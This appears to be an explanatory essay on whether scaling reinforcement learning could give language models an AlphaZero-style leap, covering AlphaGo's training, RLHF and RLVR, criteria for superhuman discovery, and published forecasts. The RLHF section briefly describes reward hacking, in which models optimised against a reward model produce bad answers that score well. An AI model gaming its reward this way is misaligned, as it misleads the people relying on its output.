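# Will scaling reinforcement learning give language models an AlphaZero-style leap?

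## What did AlphaGo and AlphaZero do, and how are language models trained?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm makes the behaviour that earned a higher reward more likely. Its best-known successes are in board games. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned without data from human games, became much stronger than AlphaGo, and found strategies that human players had not known.

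In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), describes the match as a sign that the techniques existed to begin on real scientific problems. Since 2024, some researchers and laboratory leaders have made a more specific forecast about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn mostly from human-written text, but their developers now add a growing amount of RL. The forecast is that enough RL will produce an AlphaZero-style leap, in which a system learns from its own experience to surpass the best humans and finds strategies they did not have. How well the comparison fits depends on what the Go programs did. They differ from one another more than forecasters usually acknowledge, and language model training resembles some of them more than others.

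### Reinforcement learning through the game of Go

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the current state of its environment at each step, chooses an action, and tries to collect as much reward as possible (Dingle, 2025, *Deep Reinforcement Learning 1*). In Go, the state is the position on the 19 × 19 grid, an action is placing a stone, and the environment is the rules and the opponent. The reward is zero until the game ends, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

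Go is hard for computers because its game tree is too large to search completely. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), a set of notes from Dean's reinforcement learning course at Cornell, estimates that a game lasts around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which makes a tree of about 10^360 positions. A program therefore needs a way to ignore most moves and a way to judge a position without playing the game out.

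A policy assigns a probability to each possible next move, so that the program can concentrate on the likely ones. A value estimate is a single number giving the expected result of the game from a position. Neural networks can produce both, but they need a great many games to learn from. Self-play supplies those games, since the program can play copies of itself for as long as the hardware runs.

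### AlphaGo began with human games

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a policy network to imitate human experts. They used 30 million positions from an online Go server, adjusting the network to make the move the human played in each position more probable. The network predicted the expert's move in 57% of positions outside the training data.

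In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, a copy of the network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, an update made every move it had played more probable if it had won and less probable if it had lost. This rule reinforces bad moves in won games and discourages good moves in lost ones, but these errors average out over more than a million games. The resulting policy won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program.

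Training the value network required another round of self-play. The team first trained it on complete games, but it memorised results because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same outcome. Training it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game, fixed the problem.

During a real game, AlphaGo combined these parts with tree search, exploring many possible continuations before each move. The search used the policy to pick which moves to try, and the value network and quick simulated games to judge where they led. The imitation policy worked better for suggesting moves than the RL policy, even though the RL policy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because humans pick a varied range of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. Self-play improved the final program mainly through the value network.

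This version beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. The version that played Lee Sedol five months later had larger networks, and its value network was trained in several rounds on fast games that AlphaGo played against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, later disclosed these changes and called this training a first step towards the method of AlphaGo Zero.

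### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone to reduce their territory. According to ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*, people at first took it for a mistake. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply according to Dean and 15 according to ITPro, and he lost the game. He later said he had thought of AlphaGo as a calculator of probabilities until he saw this move: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

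The engineers put the chance that a human would have played Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Dean traces that number to the imitation policy, so it is a neural network's estimate of what strong players do, not a count from human games. If AlphaGo had just followed its policy network's recommendations, it would almost never have played Move 37.

The published search rule explains how such a move can still win out. At each step of a simulated game, the search follows the move with the highest sum of two terms. One is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to so far. The other is a bonus for exploration, which the 2017 paper by Silver and colleagues writes as

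U = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

where P is the policy's probability for the move and c is a constant. With P at 1 in 10,000, an untried move has a bonus of only 0.01c after ten thousand simulations, and 0.1c after a million. The search therefore tries the move late and seldom. It returns often only if the evaluations that come back are better than those of the obvious moves. AlphaGo plays whichever move the search visited most, so Move 37 must have had high evaluations, which came from the simulated games and from a value network trained on self-play.

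The low probability is less telling on its own, because SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech retrospective, gives the same figure of one in ten thousand for a move that Lee himself played in the match.

### One training cycle of AlphaZero

The main technical difference between the 2016 AlphaGo and its 2017 successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, is that the successors used search to learn as well as to play. They also used a single network, starting from random weights, to produce both the policy and the value. Here is one cycle for a single position, with invented numbers.

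1. The network takes in the position and returns move probabilities p and a value v. Suppose it gives 0.60 to move A, 0.30 to move B and 0.10 to move C, and estimates v = 0.2, a slight advantage.
2. Tree search runs from this position, with 1,600 simulations in AlphaGo Zero's case. Each simulation follows the rule above down the tree until it reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the result feeds back into the averages along the path. Suppose A runs into a strong reply and B does not. The final visit counts are 400 for A, 1,100 for B and 100 for C.
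3. Those counts, as shares, are the search probabilities π: 0.25, 0.69 and 0.06. The program draws its move from them, so it will probably play B. Some random noise in the starting probabilities gives even unlikely moves a chance of a trial.
4. The same network and search play both sides until the game ends. The rules decide the outcome z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In chess a draw counts 0.
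5. Training then adjusts the weights θ on positions from recent games, to reduce the loss (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The squared term moves the value estimate towards the actual result, here from 0.2 towards 1 if the player to move went on to win. The middle term moves the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, so B's probability rises from 0.30 towards 0.69. The last term keeps the weights small. The updated network then plays the next games.

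The cycle improves the network because the search usually picks much stronger moves than the network does alone. The network learns to produce without search what previously took 1,600 simulations, and the next search starts from that better first guess. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) notes, in discussing training on a small budget, that there is little to learn when the search merely repeats the network's preference. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) describes how the search gives a policy target at every position as soon as it finishes, while the value target is available only after the game ends.

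### What the later systems achieved

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol in Seoul after several months of training. After 72 hours, Silver and colleagues matched the two under the time limits of the Seoul match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0. It ran on a single machine with 4 of Google's TPU chips, while its opponent used 48.

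In the same paper, the team also trained an identical network on human games as a control. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did and was at first the stronger player, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within the first 24 hours of training. The team suggests that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a qualitatively different kind of play. Its openings are consistent with this. It rediscovered several *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations, some of which human players have since studied. It was also surprisingly late to learn ladders, a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early.

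A second run with a larger network lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used nearly the same algorithm but started from human games, and it had won 60–0 online against top professionals in January 2017. Starting from human games therefore didn't prevent superhuman play, although the program that started without them ended up stronger.

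The ratings from that run also show how much search contributed during play. They use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The full program rated 5,185. The same trained network, playing its most probable move without search, rated 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui. Even after 40 days of self-play, the network was not superhuman on its own.

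AlphaZero, the general version, dropped the tricks that exploited the symmetry of the Go board. It learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, with a separate network for each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (preprint, Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, at one minute per move and lost none. The journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018), reports a longer match under slower time limits, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero also won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo, and 61% of its Go games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero.

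AlphaZero trained on chess for about nine hours and passed Stockfish after four. It used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games, which comes to about 45,000 chip-hours. Training on Go took 13 days. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, the robotics researcher Eric Jang credits the later open-source program KataGo with a 40-fold cut in the computing needed to train a very strong Go player from scratch.

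### How developers make a language model

On the tenth anniversary of the match, Hassabis wrote that Google's Gemini models use "some of the techniques we pioneered with AlphaGo" (quoted in ITPro).

A language model is a policy over text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a network with billions of weights on a vast quantity of human writing. Each update makes the tokens that the writers used a little more probable. AlphaGo's imitation network learned the same way, with moves instead of tokens. To predict the next token well across textbooks, program code and forum arguments, the network has to pick up a great deal of what the writers knew.

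A pretrained model continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore train it on examples of good replies, and then usually tune it on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the common form, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and strong optimization against it will produce bad answers that score well, which researchers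 call reward hacking.

OpenAI made this recipe standard with InstructGPT in 2022. It produces helpful chatbots, but it is unlikely to produce superhuman strategies because the reward is a prediction of what a human judge would like.

### One mathematics problem under RLVR

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judge with a program. It uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or code that has to pass tests. Developers used RLVR to build the reasoning models of 2024 and after, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

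A training prompt might be "How many positive divisors does 360 have?", with 24 stored as the correct answer. The model might make eight separate attempts, called rollouts, which differ because it draws each token at random according to its probabilities. One rollout factorises 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5, adds one to each exponent and multiplies 4 × 3 × 2 to get 24. Another lists the divisors in pairs and finds twelve pairs, which also gives 24. A third factorises correctly but forgets to add one to each exponent, and answers 6. A fourth lists the pairs but misses 8 × 45, and answers 22. The other four each make a different mistake.

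The checking program checks only the final answers. It gives 1 to the two rollouts that end in 24 and 0 to the rest, for an average of 0.25. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus that average, which is +0.75 for the correct ones and −0.25 for the wrong ones. The weight update then raises the probability of every token in the correct rollouts and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the size of the advantage. GRPO, the variant that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, also divides each advantage by the spread of the rewards and limits how much one update can change the model.

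Training on a single problem changes the model very little. After many thousands of problems, the model becomes more likely to take steps such as adding one to the exponents, or rechecking a list for missing pairs, in contexts similar to those where the steps helped. The model already produced these steps some of the time, and nobody demonstrated them during this stage.

RLVR is therefore much closer to the middle stage of the 2016 AlphaGo than to AlphaZero. Like that stage, it starts from a policy that imitates humans, completes an attempt, and reinforces or discourages every action in it equally according to the result. If a successful attempt included a pointless detour, the detour becomes more likely too. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast summary of Jang's interview, the difficulty with plain RL is working out which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer, while AlphaGo's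 search offers a better action at every move. (The claim about search is strictly true only of AlphaGo Zero's training, and even there the search's move is usually, not always, better.) Published forms of RLVR have no component that does the search's job. A reasoning model's chain of thought does some of it, since the model can try a route, notice a contradiction and turn back. But the same policy writes the attempt and judges it, whereas in AlphaZero's search tree the rules of the game determine what each move leads to.

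Self-play also adjusts its own difficulty, unlike a list of problems. AlphaZero's opponent is always about as good as AlphaZero, so there are wins and losses to learn from at every level of strength. In RLVR, if all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the weights do not change. Developers therefore have to keep finding problems that the current model solves only some of the time, and each needs an answer that a program can check.

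## What would count as an AlphaZero-style leap by a language model?

People use the phrase "Move 37" loosely. Hassabis, for example, writes that AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent, had a "Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices. Unless enthusiasts and skeptics agree on a test beforehand, they can always disagree about whether an output was surprising enough to count as a leap.

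The first three criteria below come from the definition of an AlphaZero-style leap. The other three help show how big the leap is and whether it is likely to continue.

### Six criteria and how to measure them

1. Performance above the best humans. In a board game, a match settles this. In mathematics or programming, the nearest equivalent is a set of new problems that leading specialists have also tried, working under their usual conditions. A medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad falls short, because the human contestants are school pupils working against the clock.

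2. Strategies that experts did not have and later accept. Measuring this takes a record of what people did before the system appeared and some years of watching what they do afterwards.

3. Improvement from the system's own experience. The comparison here is with the same model before reinforcement learning, using the same tools. AlphaGo Zero's skill can only have come from its own games, but a language model starts with much of what humans have written, and a brilliant answer may come from there. A fair comparison also gives the pretrained model many attempts at each problem, in case reinforcement learning only made reliable what the model could already do now and then.

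4. A break from the earlier rate of progress. Researchers can fit a trend to the scores of earlier systems and see whether the new one lies well above it, but the answer depends on the yardstick. AlphaZero's result in the 1,000-game match against Stockfish corresponds to a lead of only about 52 Elo points. Chess programs were already superhuman, and in strength AlphaZero was a modest advance on them. The break was in how quickly it learned.

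5. Continued gains without new human data. Developers would freeze everything that people supply (text, problems, reference answers, gradings) and see whether more training still helps. AlphaGo Zero passes on the strength of its 40-day run. Fresh problems written by mathematicians are human data too, so a developer who has to keep buying them has not met this criterion.

6. Breadth beyond one domain. A single model should meet the other criteria in several fields, preferably including some in which it had no reinforcement learning. AlphaZero's method was general, but each trained network played only one game.

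### New moves in professional Go

After losing 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017, the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, quote the remark as evidence of limits in human creativity. Game records can show whether professionals then learned anything from the programs.

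In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players, from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they had the superhuman program KataGo choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after each of the two. They scored the human move as 100 minus the gap in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the human's gives 49%, the human move scores 97.

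To measure novelty, the team found the first move in each game that produced a sequence of moves not in any earlier game in the database. The earlier this move came, the more novel the game. More than half of these moves came before move 10, and 99% came by move 21.

The quality of professional play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017. New moves also began to appear earlier in the game. In the team's regression, which controls for the player and the move number, new moves scored on average 0.61 points below familiar ones before AlphaGo. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09.

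Players might have achieved this by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested that explanation in several ways:

- About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of these moves rose as well.
- Moves 21 to 50 improved, although almost every position at that stage is new to the players.
- Replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would have run out.
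- The team added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, dated just before AlphaGo. The trend in novelty barely changed, so players were not simply repeating openings that programs had found.

This evidence is observational, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the novelty and the novelty caused the improvement. A natural experiment partly addresses this. The review *Computers and chess masters* reports that Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. It also cites an analysis by Choi and colleagues in which the gain in move quality levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years.

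KataGo is an imperfect judge because it belongs to the family of programs that professionals now study with. If humans adopt an error that KataGo shares with those programs, the error would count as an improvement. This probably matters little in ordinary positions, since KataGo is much stronger than any human.

The size of the effect also depends on which moves are measured. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) covers 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and finds that AI caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in opening moves. Its measures concentrate on the first two moves, where only a few choices are common, while Shin and colleagues followed the game to move 60, so both findings can be right. Human play may also have already been moving toward the AI's style. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*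 (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a replay of 300 years of human games in which a program similar to AlphaGo Zero agreed with the human move increasingly often over the centuries, with a steep rise after 2017.

Expert acceptance is an imperfect signal of an idea's quality. Beheim describes an eighth move in one Go opening that became popular in the late 1980s and had a respectable win rate, but professionals soon dropped it after the influential player Go Seigen criticised it in 1996. Experts can reject a decent idea because of who dislikes it, and presumably they could also adopt a poor one on the strength of a recommendation. Expert adoption of a language model's idea is therefore much stronger evidence when something independent, such as a proof or an experiment, also supports the idea.

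### New concepts in chess

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap: concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network for chess knowledge that humans lack and then tried to teach it to strong players. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for a position, and looked for new concepts in four steps.

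1. They take a chess position and AlphaZero's search tree, and pick out the line of play that the search prefers and some lines that it rates lower.
2. They find the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred line and a worse one. Whatever v represents is then at least as present throughout the good plan as in the bad one. (For plans that work by avoiding something, they reverse the inequality.)
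3. They keep v only if another network without the concept improves faster on such positions after seeing examples of it.
4. They keep v only if it carries information that the network's representations of AlphaZero's games contain and those of grandmasters' games do not.

In one of the resulting positions, White's queen and rook point at a weakened black king. AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 and begins regrouping on the other side of the board, although most players would continue the attack by capturing with the rook. The plan is slow and takes pressure off the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

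Four top grandmasters then tried positions of this kind, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. After the teaching, the share of positions in which each player found the right move rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%, according to the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023).

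All four improved, and one of the best players in the world began at zero, which suggests that the method finds positions where human intuition fails. But the test was small. The percentages look like fractions of twelve positions, or sixteen for the fourth player, whose gain would then be one extra position. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move, and a grandmaster who had only learned to distrust the obvious attacking move would score higher too. Nobody measured whether the four won more games afterwards.

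The design would be harder to apply to a language model. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so differences between how it represents its own games and human games are easy to interpret. Human writing shapes a language model's representations from the start, and the record of what humans know about mathematics or programming is far less complete than a database of grandmaster games.

### Hassabis's stricter test

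In his anniversary post, Hassabis sets a higher bar for creativity than AlphaGo's Move 37. He calls the move a glimpse of what AI could do, but writes that AlphaGo had found a new strategy within an existing game, while true invention would mean creating a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go.

Inventing a game is a different kind of task from learning to win one. AlphaZero received the rules and a definition of winning, and it discovered only better ways to win. Someone who invents a game has to decide what would be worth playing, and no rule scores a game for elegance. Judging the new game would also take a long time. Beheim notes that rulebooks for modern Go date back to at least 557 CE, and players are still finding new ideas in it.

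A game's depth can be roughly measured by counting the steps from a beginner to the strongest program, where the player at each step beats the one below 75% of the time. Deeper games have more steps. Elegance has no comparable measure, and almost no human inventor would pass the full test, so the test is a poor threshold for "above the best humans". It is more useful as an example of work where neither the goal nor the score exists in advance.

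### How four earlier systems do on the list

The criteria should separate systems that people often lump together. The table applies them to Deep Blue (the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997), AlphaGo, AlphaZero, and AlphaStar (which DeepMind built for the video game StarCraft II).

| Criterion | Deep Blue (1997) | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaZero (2017) | AlphaStar (2019) |
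|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the best humans | Yes, narrowly | Yes | Yes | No |
| New strategies that experts accept | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Gains from its own experience | No | Yes, after imitation | Yes, entirely | Yes, after imitation |
| Break from earlier progress | No | Yes | In learning speed more than strength | Yes |
| Gains without new human data | No | Yes, after imitation | Yes | Partly |
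| Breadth | No | No | Three games, separate networks | No |

A system can astonish experts without making an AlphaZero-style leap, as Deep Blue did. Its play in the second game of the match astonished Kasparov so much that he accused IBM of cheating, and, as Gobet and Sala recount, he maintained the charge for nearly 20 years. But Deep Blue's strength came from fast search and chess knowledge that people had built into it, not from training itself by reinforcement learning.

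AlphaGo is a mixed case. It became better than the best human players and gave them new ideas, but unlike AlphaZero, it relied on a network trained to imitate humans to suggest moves.

AlphaStar learned a great deal from its own experience but did not make an AlphaZero-style leap. After imitating recorded human games, it ranked above 84% of players on StarCraft II's official ladder. After reinforcement learning against a league of its own earlier versions and specialised opponents, it ranked above 99.8%. This put it at Grandmaster level, the top tier, but the best professionals were still better. It also relied on human data throughout training, which penalised it for straying too far from human play. A language model that reached a similar level would be very useful, but it would not have made the leap either.

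### What "superhuman" means in Go

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the program KataGo by two games to one in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026. The result, which PC Gamer reported on 5 September in *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, seems to contradict the claim that Go programs are beyond human reach.

Shin had a two-stone handicap in his 2-1 win over KataGo. It was worth about 18.5 points and gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start, according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. The time limits also favoured him. Shin had five hours per game and then 30-second periods, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). KataGo also had to stop computing while Shin was thinking, as Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026)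 reported. Still, KataGo can reportedly weigh 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. That is about sixteen times the number of simulations AlphaGo Zero ran per move in training.

Even with these advantages, Shin resigned the first game after his estimated winning chances had passed 99%. Before the match he gave himself about a 10% chance of beating KataGo, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026), and he said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible. The result therefore suggests that KataGo is still stronger than the best humans, by roughly two stones when it has little time.

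Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo also suggests how much human players have improved. Chosun Online cites an estimate that the 2016 AlphaGo would need three stones to play today's KataGo on equal terms. If that is right, a human who can win with two stones may be at least as strong as the program that beat Lee Sedol, though three games are thin evidence. Shin won the second game with what professionals call the "AlphaGo joseki". IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that this sequence settled about a quarter of the board within 53 moves, leaving KataGo less room for complications. The best human player relied on an opening that a program had made popular, a good example of experts accepting a machine's strategy.

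Deliberate attacks on Go programs are a more serious qualification. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played Go so badly that human amateurs could beat it. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring because KataGo detected the danger too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, learned the method and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help during play. Pelrine therefore won a series against KataGo before Shin did, and without a handicap.

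KataGo probably has this weakness because it learned from games against itself, and a player of its own kind seldom sets up such positions. It is superhuman against anyone who tries to play good Go, but someone who has studied its failures can beat it. A language model might likewise solve more of the ordinary problems in a field than any specialist and still fail on problems that an opponent picks to exploit it. It would meet the performance criterion on the ordinary problems, but its worst cases would need to be reported separately, especially where people might attack it or rely on every answer.

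### Weak, medium and strong forms of the claim

Breadth is where claims about language models differ most, and three versions are worth keeping apart.

In the weak form of the leap, reinforcement learning takes a language model past the best humans in one domain, such as competitive programming or formal theorem proving, and experts in that domain adopt strategies it found. AlphaZero did this for each of its three games. The case would be stronger if the gains continued without new human data or broke clearly from the earlier trend, because either would make it less likely that the usual improvements in data explain the result.

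The medium form is a leap in all checkable domains, meaning fields where a program can score results reliably and with little compute. These include much of mathematics and programming, and engineering problems that a computer can simulate. A model that surpassed the best mathematicians but not the best programmers would satisfy only the weak form.

The strong form extends the leap to open-ended work, where no program can check whether the result is good. Examples include Hassabis's game, choosing a research question, running an organisation and writing a novel.

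Most professions include some work that fits the medium form and some that fits the strong form. A computer can check a formal proof, but it can't check whether the theorem was worth proving. Tests can show that a program gives the right outputs without showing that other engineers will be able to maintain it. Laboratory science is harder to classify, because an experiment gives a result that no human judge controls, but it is often slow and expensive, sometimes taking months. Laboratory work fits the medium form where a fast and accurate simulation can replace the experiment, and the strong form where it includes deciding which experiments to run and waiting for the results.

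## Who has forecast such a leap, and what exactly did they predict?

The best-known forecasts fall into three periods. In 2024, forecasters worried that developers would run out of human text and saw self-play as a way around the shortage. In early 2025, after DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1, they could extrapolate from a working method. By 2026, some people claimed that language models had already made surprising moves like AlphaZero's.

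### 2024: what to do when the text runs out

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, called it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do the intellectual work of human professionals, would arrive by 2027. His case is mostly an extrapolation. In the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, models went, by his comparison, from the abilities of a preschooler to those of a smart high-school student. Computing power for training grows roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms add about another threefold gain. Developers also keep removing handicaps, for example by turning a chatbot into an agent that can use a computer. If all this continues, another jump of the same size should arrive by 2027.

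Aschenbrenner uses AlphaGo to answer the objection that the internet holds only so much good text. He compares pretraining to AlphaGo's first stage, when it imitated human games. Language models still lacked an equivalent of the second stage, in which AlphaGo played against itself and became superhuman, and he treats finding one as a research problem that the laboratories have to solve. *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1*, a digest of the essays, compares current models, which skim everything once, to a student who speed-reads all their textbooks in the first month of school. A student who ponders the problems in one mathematics book gets far more from the same pages. The digest adds that Aschenbrenner was encouraged by insiders such as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who seemed optimistic about the shortage.

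His date therefore comes from the trend in compute, and he uses the AlphaGo comparison to explain why the trend need not stop. The comparison works best for subjects like mathematics, where a student working alone can check whether an answer is right.

Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero and later co-founded the start-up Reflection AI, gave a more technical forecast in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*. The transcript is undated, but he says he started AI research in 2012, twelve years earlier, which puts the interview at about 2024. He thought language models had their AlphaGo moment when ChatGPT came out. He expected their AlphaZero moment, when more compute "directly translates to increased intelligence without human intervention", within five years.

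Antonoglou has in mind the AlphaZero cycle, in which a network learns to imitate its own search. For a language model, planning would produce several possible continuations. A reward model, or the language model's own feedback, would pick the best ones, and the language model would learn to imitate them. He saw Q*, a method that OpenAI had reportedly developed but not published, as an attempt at this.

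The substitution in that recipe matters because a real win or loss corrected AlphaZero's value network, which was also only an estimate, after every game. A language model that grades its own essay gets no such correction. Antonoglou admits that the naive form, in which a model trains on its own output, had already failed, and he expects better methods to come with investment.

Antonoglou also draws a lesson about reliability, but it needs qualifying. In the fourth game in Seoul, Lee Sedol's 78th move exploited a blind spot. AlphaGo evaluated the move as a mistake and continued to rate its own position as winning. Antonoglou says the team tried several fixes, and the most effective was to combine a bigger network, more self-play and a better algorithm, after which the blind spots disappeared. But years later Kellin Pelrine won games against KataGo, a program trained by much the same method.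 Scale and self-play had removed the failures that DeepMind collected in its benchmark, but not all failures. Language-model agents are also much less reliable to begin with. Antonoglou himself describes agents of the time as succeeding once in two attempts, or once in ten.

### 2025: forecasts after DeepSeek-R1

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made "Move 37" a general term in a post on X in January 2025, about a week after R1 appeared. He defined it as an action that an AI discovers through reinforcement learning and that is new, surprising and secretly brilliant even to human experts. He wrote that only large-scale reinforcement learning, not imitation of experts, can produce such actions. He saw faint early signs in the new reasoning models, which had learned to backtrack and to try a problem from several angles without being programmed to. He didn't think a language model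 had yet produced a real equivalent of Move 37. He thought the technology was on track to produce one but gave no date.

By October 2025 he sounded more cautious. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that genuine agents felt about a decade away and that the field's early enthusiasm for training agents on games had been a misstep. Even so, in a review of the year quoted by Willison (2025), he described RLVR as the major new stage of training and said it led models to develop strategies that look like reasoning.

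The most precise forecast is in *The promise of reasoning models* (2025), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI. It starts from the premise that pretraining teaches a model from what humans have already produced, so reinforcement learning (RL) has much more potential to take the model past them. Researchers had known for years that RL worked in Go and StarCraft, but not whether it would work for mathematical reasoning, which seems to need broad knowledge of the world. Earlier attempts to improve language models with AlphaGo-style tree search had brought only modest gains. R1 then improved a great deal when rewarded only for correct final answers.

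The essay emphasizes how little DeepSeek spent on R1's reinforcement learning, only about $1 million by an earlier Epoch estimate, while leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pretraining a single model. R1's scores had risen predictably with more RL compute, so the essay argues that results will improve greatly once laboratories raise their RL budgets by another few orders of magnitude. It compares the situation with the years just before the Seoul match, when DeepMind scaled up compute and surprised most forecasters.

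From this the essay derives a roughly 3 in 5 chance that, by the end of 2027, an AI will outperform the top human mathematicians at proving arbitrary theorems. Given any mathematical statement, the AI would have 30 days to find and identify a correct proof or disproof. It would have to succeed more often on average than any individual human mathematician could in the same time.

Theorem proving is the clearest example of what the essay calls pure reasoning tasks, which also include competitive programming. For these tasks, the pretraining text contains a lot of relevant material, and a program or another language model that judges reliably can easily verify a solution. According to the essay, gains are also plausible in legal writing, financial modelling and theoretical science, where good work is easy to recognise though nobody can prove it correct. Its example is the philosopher Paul Grice's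 1975 paper *Logic and Conversation*, whose argument most readers accept as strong.

On this account, most paid work fails at least one condition. Instructions for video-editing software are all over the internet, but the judgement that makes each cut look right is not written down anywhere a model can use, and a person has to spend time checking whether an edit was good. A robot arm may need several minutes for one attempt at loading a dishwasher, which gives far too few rewards to learn from. The essay therefore predicts AI mathematicians that surpass the best humans alongside AI office workers that still struggle with ordinary company software. It also does not expect reasoning models to automate all of AI research within a few years, since much of that research depends on experiments.

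### 2026: claims that it has happened

In the anniversary post where he credits AlphaEvolve with a Move 37 moment, Hassabis expects three ingredients to prove critical for AGI: Gemini's models of the world, AlphaGo's search and planning techniques, and specialised tools such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Reinforcement learning is only part of that mixture. Two months later, in May 2026, he told Axios that AGI could arrive within four years or sooner, citing his growing confidence that the leading laboratories are on the right technical path.

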